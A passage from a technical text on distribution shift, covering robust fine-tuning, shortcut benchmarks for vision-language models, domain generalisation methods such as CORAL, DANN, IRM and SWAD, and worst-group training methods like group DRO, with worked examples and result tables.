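The correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.86 on the full set of X-rays and −0.60 on the selected 55,000. It stayed positive on random subsets, so smaller samples alone don't explain the reversal. The reversal was weaker but still present when the models used for the search and for the check had different kinds of architecture.

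The 77% is easy to misread. Suppose that, out of 100 images, a better model gets 20 right that a weaker model got wrong, gets 10 wrong that the weaker model got right, and does the same on the other 70. Its accuracy is 10 points higher overall, but if the 20 gains are left out, it gets 10 fewer of the remaining 80 images right. The trend is then reversed on 80% of the data, although the better model does worse on only 10% of the images. The X-ray result shows that better models consistently do worse on some patients, but not that they do worse on most.

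Some of those losses may also be label errors. In a yes-or-no task, a model that correctly reads a mislabelled X-ray is marked wrong, while a weaker model may match the bad label by luck. Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation near zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, and they take this as evidence that the method doesn't just pick out hard or mislabelled cases. But nearly every model fails on those examples, so there is little variation to correlate with anything. Mislabelled cases of medium difficulty could still contribute to the reversal.

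Some evidence suggests that the subsets are more than label errors. Smaller and larger subsets overlapped more than expected by chance, and the X-ray subsets differed from the full set in sex, race and some clinical findings. What the selected examples have in common is much less clear for other datasets, and language models described them inconsistently.

Few teams can train thousands of models, but most can compare the old model with the new one. They can list the examples that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, then sort them by user, region or topic, which should reveal the larger regressions. This check would have caught the newer Whisper model's extra errors on Indian-accented speech.

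### Have the test domains become familiar?

General vision-language models did not show the reversal when they classified images zero-shot. Their accuracy on the familiar domains correlated positively with their accuracy on the OODSelect subsets, with coefficients from 0.62 to 1.00. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. The models had no task-specific training, so both sets of images may have been equally unfamiliar to them. The datasets are also public, so both sets may have been in the pretraining data.

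In *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how unusual the domains in standard benchmarks were relative to one another, and found that the domains within each benchmark clustered. This clustering and CLIP's high zero-shot accuracy suggest that moving between those domains is no longer a hard test for CLIP.

They then fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset's distance from ImageNet by averaging a measure of how unusual its images were and a measure of how unusual its class names were. The higher a dataset's score, the less fine-tuning helped compared with zero-shot CLIP, with a correlation of −0.76. The correlation was −0.10 for the image measure alone and −0.61 for the class-name measure alone. Unfamiliar categories therefore seem to explain more of the pattern than an unfamiliar visual style.

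Retraining a model on data that excludes the test domains is a more direct check. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this with CLIP in 2024, its performance under shift got worse, which suggests that part of its apparent robustness came from similar images in its original pretraining data.

Because retraining is expensive, Son and colleagues made an existing CLIP model "unlearn" DomainNet, a benchmark of object images in six styles. They trained it not to distinguish DomainNet images from random noise, while continuing ordinary training on other images. The middle column shows a control model that received only the ordinary training.

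| Test images | Original CLIP | Control | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% |
| Average over the 33 datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% |

Unlearning lowered accuracy on sketches by 11.7 points compared with the control, but also lowered it by 3.2 points on ImageNet. A model that had never seen a sketch might do better than this one, because nobody would have trained it to treat sketches as noise. The experiment is therefore a rough stress test and doesn't estimate how CLIP would do on a domain it had never seen.

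A deployed product benefits if its pretrained model has already seen data from the product's domain. For example, a shop that sorts customers' drawings benefits from a model trained on millions of drawings. A factory with its own sensors, or a hospital with an unusual scanner, can't assume the same coverage. Teams in that position should give little weight to public benchmark scores and test on private examples that the model can't have seen.

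### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Fine-tuning usually raises accuracy on the team's own data but can reduce the robustness that made the pretrained model attractive. Miller and colleagues describe research from the same period that found models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during fine-tuning. The risk is greatest when the fine-tuning data cover only some of the eventual users, as when a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its first customers' prompts.

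Kumar and colleagues explained in 2022 how this can happen. For example, suppose a pretrained model computes one feature, $h = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the right output is $h$ itself. A new last layer multiplies $h$ by $v$, so the ideal value of $v$ is 1. In the fine-tuning data, $x_2$ is always 0, so $b_2$ never changes.

If $v$ starts at 0 and training adjusts all the weights together, training stops when $vb_1 = 1$. With very small training steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its starting value of −1, so training ends with $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The model then fits the fine-tuning data perfectly, but for an input from a new domain with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, it outputs $vb_2 \approx 0.79$ instead of 1. Training raised $b_1$ to make up for a last-layer weight $v$ that was still too small, but left $b_2$ at 1, so the two parts of the feature no longer match.

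Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to train the last layer first:

1. Freeze the pretrained model and train only a new last layer on the task.
2. Starting from that layer, unfreeze the rest and fine-tune the whole model, usually with a low learning rate.

In the example, the first step brings $v$ to 1. This leaves no error for the second step to correct, so $b_1$ stays at 1 and the output in the new domain is right. Real models still have errors after the first step, so the second step will change their features somewhat, but it starts from a sensible last layer instead of an arbitrary one.

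WiSE-FT, which Wortsman and colleagues published in 2022, instead averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

1. Save the weights of the zero-shot model, $\theta_0$.
2. Fine-tune it as usual to get $\theta_1$.
3. Combine each pair of corresponding weights:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

4. Try several values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and choose one using validation data from both familiar and shifted domains.

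At $\alpha = 0$ the result is the original model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the fine-tuned one. Trying another value requires no further training, and the averaged model takes no more compute to run than either of those two. If a team has no shifted validation data, $\alpha = 0.5$ is a reasonable starting point. Averaging makes sense here because the fine-tuned model started from the original weights. Averaging the weights of two unrelated models would usually produce a model that doesn't work.

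WiSE-FT also needs an original model that can already do the task, as CLIP can when given the class names. Training the last layer first is more natural for a model that starts without a suitable one. With either remedy, one can also check ordinary training settings, since Miller and colleagues found that the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, affected how well fine-tuned models did on images from new cameras.

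Neither remedy adds knowledge that the original model lacked. When Son and colleagues applied existing robust fine-tuning methods to the CLIP model that had unlearned DomainNet, performance fell significantly. Staying close to the original weights helps only if those weights work in the new domain.

### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Pretraining on huge and varied data does not remove every spurious correlation. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests for those that remain. In one kind of test case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and a model that associates umbrellas with rain may say that the weather is rainy.

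The researchers started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to spurious correlations, and human reviewers agreed on 194. For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate when the feature was present.

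Fifteen models were tested on the original questions, on the generated images with the misleading feature, and on ordinary questions from the same sources. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original questions | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
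| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5% | 38.1% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original questions, but the researchers chose questions that GPT-4o got wrong, and other models are likely to share some of its errors. The 124 cases are only 0.2% of the initial questions. The true share of failures from shortcuts may be higher, since the search began with one model's mistakes, but SpuriVerse measures how bad these cases are and does not estimate how common they are.

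Better models tended to resist the shortcuts better. Across all 15, accuracy on ordinary questions correlated with accuracy on the generated images at about 0.79. The larger Llama model was an exception, as it was more accurate than the smaller one on ordinary questions but less accurate on both sets of misleading ones. The tested models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may well score higher. The gap of at least 30 points for every model is still a good reason to test for shortcuts separately.

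A prompt that warned about misleading features and asked the model to describe them before answering raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. It lowered the score on ordinary questions by about two points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on generated images of some shortcuts raised its score on other shortcuts from 35.2% to 78.4%. Training on the original questions alone raised it only to 45.6%. The test set had about 25 questions, so the smaller gain is weak evidence, but the larger one is well beyond what chance would explain.

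Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to look at the whole scene. But the obvious answer was always wrong in the training images, so the model may instead have learned to avoid obvious answers. That would fit the drop of about 14% in its overall performance. A team that tries this should also train on plenty of images where the umbrella does mean rain.

### Correcting the model in a few directions

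Sometimes the pretrained model has learned the right features but the last layer uses them badly. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) propose a small correction for this case in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. Their method, MARLA, works as follows:

1. Train a model as usual on 80% of the training data.
2. On the other 20%, find the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the correct label of each example, and weight the example in proportion to $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$.
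3. Find the $k$ directions in which the model's features vary most among the weighted examples.
4. Keep the model fixed and train a correction to its output that can use only those directions.

With $\gamma = 5$, an example whose correct label got a probability of 10% counts about 70 times as much as one whose label got 95%. The correction changes the model's raw class scores $f(x)$ to

$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = f(x) + A^\top V_k^\top e(x)$$

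where $e(x)$ is the feature vector, $V_k$ holds the chosen directions and $A$ is the only part that training changes. For two classes and ten directions, $A$ has 20 numbers. Retraining the whole last layer of a model with 2,048 features would change about 4,100.

The table compares standard training with MARLA when neither training nor tuning used any group annotations:

| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, MARLA | Average, standard | Average, MARLA |
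|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1% | 90.1% | 84.1% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 57.6% | 82.8% | 95.0% | 95.2% |
| CheXpert X-rays | 41.7% | 75.3% | 88.6% | 79.6% |
| CivilComments | 63.2% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 91.4% |
| MIMIC-IV intensive-care records | 72.1% | 78.2% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 69.7% | 81.0% | 81.2% |
| GRACE heart patients | 93.3% | 94.2% | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The gain on heart patients is within the variation between runs. On the X-rays, MARLA lowered average accuracy by 9 points, and retraining the last layer with balanced classes reached 74.6% on the worst group, almost as high as MARLA. On Waterbirds the same method reached only 76.3%, so restricting the correction to a few directions seems to matter there. Letting the correction use every direction lowered worst-group accuracy to 82.0% on Waterbirds and 56.4% on the X-rays.

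MARLA is especially vulnerable to wrong labels, because a good model gives them a low probability and MARLA then gives them a high weight. The correction also can't recover information that the features lack. A team can test for this by freezing the pretrained model, training a new last layer on labelled data from the new domain, and measuring its accuracy on held-out data from that domain. If the new layer does well, the features are good enough and a small correction may suffice. If it does badly despite plenty of labels, the team should try a different pretrained model or train more than the last layer.

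## Training for domains the model has not seen

A team with labelled data from several domains can use the differences between them to prepare a model for new domains. Some methods penalise the model for behaving differently across the training domains, while others vary the training images or average the model's weights. In large comparisons, the general-purpose methods have rarely done much better than well-tuned standard training.

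### Making the domains look alike

CORAL, which Sun and Saenko published in 2016, compares the features that a model computes for each domain, usually the activations of its last hidden layer. Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a batch with examples from several domains.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu_d$ and covariance matrix $C_d$ of the features for each domain in the batch.
3. Update the model to lower its prediction loss plus a penalty for differences between the domains.

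With $D$ domains, and apart from scaling constants, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} R_d(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{d<d'} \Big(\lVert \mu_d - \mu_{d'}\rVert^2 + \lVert C_d - C_{d'}\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

where $R_d$ is the risk on domain $d$, the last term adds up the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Adversarial training can match more than means and covariances. In a domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), a second classifier $c$ tries to identify the domain from the features, and the feature extractor $\phi$ learns to make it fail:

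$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\;\max_{c}\;\; \frac{1}{D}\sum_d R_d(w\circ\phi) - \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(c\circ\phi)$$

Here $w$ is the classifier that predicts the label, and $L_{\text{domain}}$ is the loss of the domain classifier. In practice, both parts train at once. The domain classifier's gradient changes sign before it reaches the feature extractor, so each update pushes the extractor to make the domain harder to identify, and if training succeeds, the domain classifier does no better than chance.

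Both methods can increase errors when label frequencies differ between domains. Suppose that half of the slides at hospital A contain a tumour but only 10% of those at hospital B do. If the features have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, the model must flag the same share of slides, $s$, at each. Its error rate is at least $|0.5-s|$ at A and $|s-0.1|$ at B. These bounds add up to at least 0.4, so the average error rate across the two hospitals is at least 20%, even if every tumour is plainly visible.

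CORAL has a milder form of this problem. A perfect feature, equal to 1 for tumours and 0 otherwise, has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25 at A, and a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.09 at B, so it incurs a penalty of $0.4^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.19$. The model can lower the penalty by shrinking the feature and enlarging the last layer's weights to compensate, or by making tumours and healthy tissue look more alike. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) object more generally that the distribution of whatever determines the label can change between domains, so forcing it to match enforces the wrong kind of invariance.

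A variant called class-conditional DANN matches features separately within each class, so tumour slides only need to resemble other tumour slides. This removes the conflict with label frequencies, but the method needs enough examples of each class from each domain.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose instead, lets the features' distribution vary. It looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every domain. Checking this exactly would mean training a classifier for each domain at every step, so the practical version multiplies the model's output $\Phi(x)$ by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and measures whether changing $w$ would lower the loss in any domain:

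$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_d \left[ R_d(\Phi) + \lambda \left(\frac{\partial R_d(w\,\Phi)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2 \right]$$

If $w$ were free to change, the model could shrink its features and raise $w$ to compensate, which would lower the penalty without changing any prediction.

The coloured digits in DomainBed show how the penalty works. A model can predict the label from a digit's shape or from its colour, but the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain. With labels coded as 1 and −1 and squared loss, a rule that outputs $a$ or $-a$ and has the correct sign with probability $p$ has the lowest loss at $a = 2p-1$, and the slope of that loss with respect to $w$ is $2a(a-(2p-1))$.

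| | Colour rule | Digit rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the two training domains | 80% and 90% | 75% and 75% |
| Best output size in each | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Output size with the lowest average loss | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average loss | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Slope in each domain | 0.14 and −0.14 | 0 and 0 |
| Average penalty before multiplying by $\lambda$ | 0.0196 | 0 |
| Accuracy in the test domain | 10% | 75% |

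Standard training selects the colour rule because its loss is lower. But the colour rule's predictions are slightly too confident in one training domain and not confident enough in the other, so it incurs a penalty. Its total is $0.51 + 0.0196\lambda$, which exceeds the digit rule's total of 0.75 when $\lambda$ is above about 12. A model that can combine the two rules will still use colour a little at any finite $\lambda$.

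IRM requires the strength of the spurious correlation to differ between the training domains. If colour matched the label 85% of the time in both domains, its slope would be zero in both and IRM would keep it. For the same reason, shuffling the domains together before training removes the information IRM needs.

The penalty is also hard to tune. The search settings in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) keep $\lambda$ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 training steps, then raise it to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. The paper reports failures of the practical penalty in further experiments with coloured digits.

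### How many domains IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when IRM finds the right features. In their model, each example has some features with a fixed link to the label and $d_e$ "environmental" features whose link varies by domain. Both kinds follow bell curves centred on opposite values for the two labels, and the team has unlimited data from $E$ training domains. If the model is linear and the inputs are a linear mixture of these features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when

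$$E > d_e$$

With $d_e$ domains or fewer, IRM relies on environmental features. It can even select a predictor that uses only those features, because that predictor can have a lower training loss than the invariant one.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail to reject unstable features because several of them can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose stain colour and image brightness both happen to be linked to tumours. At hospital A, their averages are 3 and 1 for tumour slides and −3 and −1 for healthy ones. At hospital B, they are 1 and 3 for tumour slides and −1 and −3 for healthy ones. Each feature's link to the label changes between hospitals, but their sum averages 4 for tumour slides and −4 for healthy ones at both. If the spread is also the same, nothing in the data from these hospitals would lead IRM to reject the sum. A third hospital with averages of 2 and 1 for tumour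 slides would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average 3 there.

In general, a misleading combination has $d_e$ weights and must satisfy one equation per training domain. The coloured digits have one environmental feature and two training domains, so they meet the condition. The tumour slides in WILDS come from only three training hospitals, which under this theory would be enough to rule out two environmental features, but real images probably have many more.

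For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can come close to the best possible IRM score and behave almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training domains, yet act like a standard model in a sufficiently different domain. If the environmental correlations reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but a good IRM score on the training domains can't rule one out. Similar results hold for several later variants, including one that penalises differences in risk between domains.

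### Varying the feature that changes

If a team knows what differs between domains, it can vary that feature directly during training. Tumour slides are a good example, because hospitals stain tissue with the same dyes but get different colours. A typical stain augmentation works as follows:

1. Convert each pixel's brightness to a logarithmic scale, on which the effects of the dyes approximately add up.
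2. Separate the result into the amounts of the two usual dyes, haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink).
3. Multiply each amount by a random number near 1 and add a small random shift, using the same numbers for the whole image.
4. Convert the image back to ordinary colours and keep its original label.

A model trained on many such versions can't rely on one hospital's exact shade. Stain normalisation instead converts every slide to a standard colour, so it must also run on each new slide after release.

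Targeted augmentation did far better than general-purpose methods on the unseen WILDS hospital. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* describes augmentation as a way of removing features, and its main risk is removing one the model needs. For example, a plant disease app trained on randomly recoloured leaves could learn to ignore yellowing, which is often a symptom. A developer should therefore vary a feature only over the range that new domains are likely to contain, and ask an expert whether the original label still holds.

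### Averaging weights during training

SWAD, which Cha and colleagues published in 2021, changes neither the data nor the loss. It averages the weights from many steps of a single training run:

1. Train as usual and regularly measure the loss on held-out data from the training domains.
2. When that loss stops improving, start averaging the weights after every training step.
3. Stop when the loss has clearly risen again.
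4. Use the averaged weights, after recalculating any stored statistics that the network uses to normalise its activations.

If averaging runs from step $t_s$ to step $t_e$, the final weights are

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{t_e - t_s + 1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e} \theta_t$$

Late in training, the weights tend to move around within a region of low loss. Averaging them over many steps usually gives weights nearer the middle of that region, where small changes raise the loss only a little. Cha and colleagues argue that such "flat" solutions also lose less accuracy when the data shift. WiSE-FT averages only two sets of weights.

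Cha and colleagues reported that SWAD achieved better average results than earlier methods on five of the DomainBed datasets. It requires no domain labels and little more compute than one ordinary run, so it is easy to add to standard training.

### Comparisons with standard training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested standard training (ERM) and eight other methods on the seven DomainBed datasets. They tried 20 random choices of settings for each method and held-out domain, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. The table gives average accuracy on unseen domains under three rules for choosing the settings. Group DRO is mainly a method for subpopulation shift, and here it treats each domain as a group.

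| Method | Chosen on familiar domains | Chosen by leaving out one training domain | Chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Class-conditional DANN | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method, including the three not shown here, beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them. On PACS, for example, it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and add that the other methods might also improve with such techniques. Earlier papers had often compared new methods with weaker versions of ERM, so part of the reported progress probably came from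 weak baselines.

IRM had one large gain, on coloured digits, where it scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%, but only when the settings were chosen on the test domain. When the settings were chosen on the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM scored 52.0%. Using colour improves accuracy on the training domains, so accuracy there is a bad guide to how strong a penalty against colour should be.

Koh and colleagues found much the same on natural shifts. These are their results on the WILDS tasks with unseen domains, in the same metrics as before:

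| Task | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Tumour slides | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell images | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Wheat heads | 51.2 | not tested | not tested | 47.9 |
| Satellite land use | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Wealth | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Product reviews | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
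| Code completion | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

CORAL beat ERM on one of eight tasks, and IRM and group DRO beat ERM on none. Some of the gaps are small. On the tumour slides, scores vary widely between training runs, but CORAL scored 10.8 points below ERM over ten runs, which is very unlikely to be chance. The evidence that IRM did worse than ERM there is weaker, and group DRO's lower score could easily be noise.

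Differences in label frequency don't explain this pattern. CORAL lost the most accuracy on the tumour task, where Koh and colleagues gave every hospital equal numbers of tumour and healthy images. Its only gain was on the camera-trap task, where the mix of animals varies greatly between cameras. IRM didn't help on that task, even with 243 cameras to train on. Koh and colleagues suspect that their estimate of the IRM penalty was biased for cameras with few images.

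The comparison also gave ERM some advantages. Koh and colleagues generally tuned settings such as the learning rate for ERM and reused them for the other methods, then tried only three penalty strengths for CORAL and four for IRM. Their batches had eight examples per domain by default, which is very few for estimating the covariance of hundreds of features. Better tuning might have narrowed some gaps. But on the tumour slides, the search selected the weakest penalty they tried for both CORAL and IRM, so a stronger one was unlikely to help.

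### A 2026 test of newer methods

Newer methods have done somewhat better, at least for models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on six datasets in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, training 7,402 networks in all. They used the same data splits and underlying networks for every method, tried each method's default settings plus ten random alternatives, and applied the same selection rule, which used only familiar domains. The table shows average accuracy on unseen domains after training on several others. The inputs for the two action tasks were video and audio.

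| Task | What differs in the new domain | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens | Kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters | Kind of performer | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults from vibration and sound | Operating speed | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative sentiment in video clips | Dataset, and in some cases language | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

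MBCD randomly drops some inputs during training and learns from a running average of its own weights. MOOSA adds tasks to training, such as predicting the features of one kind of input from those of another.

The paper calls the gains over ERM "marginal", which fits the sentiment result but not the gains of 5 points on kitchens and 8 on motors. Those figures use the best method in each row, though, so they overstate what a team could expect without knowing in advance which method to pick. MBCD was the best method on kitchens but the worst on motors, where it scored below ERM.

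MOOSA was more accurate than ERM in all ten combinations of task and input types that Dong and colleagues tested with several training domains, a stronger record than the paper's summary suggests. But when they replaced the convolutional networks for video and audio with transformers, MOOSA fell about one point below ERM on both action tasks, and MBCD's lead on the kitchen task shrank from 5.1 points to 0.7. These methods' gains may therefore not carry over to a team that uses a different network.

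The comparison did not include CORAL or IRM. The tested method most similar to DANN was JAT, which applies adversarial training both to each kind of input and to their combination. It beat ERM by 3.2 points on kitchens and by about one point or less on the other three tasks in the table.

Training on more domains helped ERM more than switching to any specialised method did:

| Task | ERM, one training domain | ERM, several | Gain from more domains | Largest gain from a method |
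|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | 51.3% | 59.8% | 8.5 | 5.1 |
| Humans, animals and cartoons | 61.5% | 68.9% | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| Motors | 42.6% | 69.9% | 27.3 | 8.3 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that one additional, varied domain helps more than any method they tested. The motor result overstates the benefit of a single added domain, because those models trained on three domains instead of one. More domains also meant more data, so the study doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of quantity. For a team deciding between collecting data at another site and spending months on a new algorithm, collecting data still looks better.

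The benchmark also tested two general pretrained models, CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, without training them on the tasks. The largest CLIP model scored 91.1% on humans, animals and cartoons, far above every specialised method. On kitchens, the best general model scored only 39.7%, 20 points below ERM. Newer general models may do better on kitchens, but a team with unusual inputs such as motor vibration will often still need to train its own model.

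Models that were accurate on clean data from a new domain were not always accurate when a sensor was faulty. SimMMDG, which separates what video and audio have in common from what is specific to each, ranked second on clean recordings of humans, animals and cartoons but seventh when the video was blurred. Removing the video lowered every method's accuracy by 36 to 44 points, while removing the sound lowered it by at most about 3. Randomly hiding the video or the sound during training raised ERM's accuracy on sound alone from 28.5% to 32.7% and left its accuracy with both inputs almost unchanged. This makes it a sensible precaution for any product whose camera or microphone might fail, though 32.7% is still poor.

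Average accuracy also hid a failure to recognise drinking. When cartoon characters were the new domain, no method recognised this action more than about a quarter of the time, and most of the gains in average accuracy came from easier actions. CMRF, another of the specialised methods, was slightly more accurate than ERM on this dataset, but it was the worst of all nine methods at giving its wrong answers lower confidence than its right ones.

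### Choosing among trained models

Every method here has settings to choose, and the choice can matter more than the method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method for unseen domains is incomplete until its developers say how to choose its settings without data from the test domain. They compared three rules:

- **Familiar domains:** hold out some examples from every training domain and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them.
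- **Leave one domain out:** train with each domain held out in turn, choose the settings with the best average accuracy on the held-out domains, then retrain on all of them.
- **Test domain:** choose on labelled examples from the test domain. This breaks the rules of domain generalisation, but it shows how much better selection could help.

ERM's average accuracy was 67.0% when models were selected on familiar domains and 63.8% when they were selected by leaving one domain out. Most of that gap comes from the coloured digits, where ERM scored 52.0% and 34.2%. Without that dataset, the averages are 69.5% and 68.7%, so the case for selecting on familiar domains is much weaker than it appears from the overall averages.

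On WILDS, ERM did as well or better when Koh and colleagues chose its settings on their separate validation domains:

| Task | Chosen on familiar domains | Chosen on other unseen domains |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides | 65.8 | 70.3 |
| Camera traps | 29.8 | 31.0 |
| Satellite land use | 31.9 | 32.8 |
| Wealth | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Product reviews | 53.8 | 53.8 |
| Code completion | 67.9 | 67.9 |

The only large difference is on the tumour slides, and the variation between runs makes even that one uncertain. It also came with a drop in accuracy at the training hospitals, from 98.7% to 93.2%.

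The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the procedures differ. Holding out one of three training domains means choosing settings with models trained on two domains, although the final model will train on all three. The coloured digits have only two training domains, so each trial model learns from one. WILDS provides separate validation domains, so its trial models can use all the training domains. The camera-trap dataset has 32 validation domains, so one unusual camera can't decide the outcome.

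A single validation domain is a much weaker guide to which method will do best in an unseen domain. CORAL and IRM both scored 86.2% at the validation hospital, compared with 84.9% for ERM, but did worse than ERM at the test hospital. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its slides looked the most distinctive, so the validation hospital was probably an unusually poor guide to it.

With dozens of similar domains, such as cameras or customers, a team should set several aside and choose the model with the best average score on them. With only three or four, it usually can't spare one, so it should choose the model using held-out examples from all of them and use the leave-one-out scores to see how much results vary between domains. ERM should get as many trials as any method it is compared with. When scores vary as much between runs as they do on the tumour slides, the comparison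 also needs around ten runs of each method.

If the team can get a small labelled sample from the new domain, choosing the model on that sample is better than using either rule. Choosing the model on data from the test domain raised ERM's accuracy from 47.2% to 52.7% on DomainBed's camera-trap photographs, with no change to the training data or the method. The team then needs a second sample from the new domain to measure the model's accuracy, because the score on the first will be slightly too high.

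## Training for the groups a model serves worst

Several training methods can raise a model's accuracy on the group it serves worst by giving some examples more influence than others. They differ mainly in how many group labels they need. Some need a label for every training example, some only for a small held-out set, and some need none. Better accuracy for poorly served groups can also keep their members from leaving, which would reduce the data available from those groups.

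### Resampling and reweighting

With annotation throughout, the simplest approach gives every group the same total influence, whatever its size. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, compare three ways of doing this. Subsetting discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. Upsampling keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often, so the same few examples from a small group keep reappearing. Upweighting samples as usual but multiplies the loss of each example by a weight that is larger for smaller groups. With $n$ examples in $G$ groups, and $n_g$ of them in group $g$, the weight is

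$$w_g = \frac{n}{G\,n_g}$$

On Waterbirds, subsetting would leave 224 of the 4,795 training photographs. Upweighting would keep all 4,795 but count each of the 56 waterbirds on land 62 times as much as a landbird on land.

Upsampling and upweighting have the same effect on average. When Hill and colleagues used them to balance the groups in CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training, perhaps because the network memorised the few examples that these methods emphasise. Subsetting avoided the collapse, but it can discard too much data. Using it to balance only the classes in Waterbirds cuts the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, and Hill and colleagues found that this reduced worst-group accuracy.

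Large weights also magnify the effect of wrong labels. A mislabelled waterbird on land would count 62 times as much as a correctly labelled landbird on land. Upweighting also failed on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, which Hill and colleagues attribute to noise in its small groups.

### Group DRO

Fixed weights help small groups, but a small group may be easy and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead adjusts the weights according to how well the model is doing on each group. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues developed, every group starts with the same weight $q_g$, and each training step has four parts:

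1. Measure the loss $L_g$ of each group on a batch of examples.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta L_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with the weighted gradient, $\sum_g q_g \nabla L_g$.

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 0.5. The multipliers are $e^{0.1} = 1.11$ and $e^{0.6} = 1.82$, so the new weights are about 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses never changed, the second group's weight would reach 0.73 after two steps and 0.99 after ten. In practice, that group's loss falls during training, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

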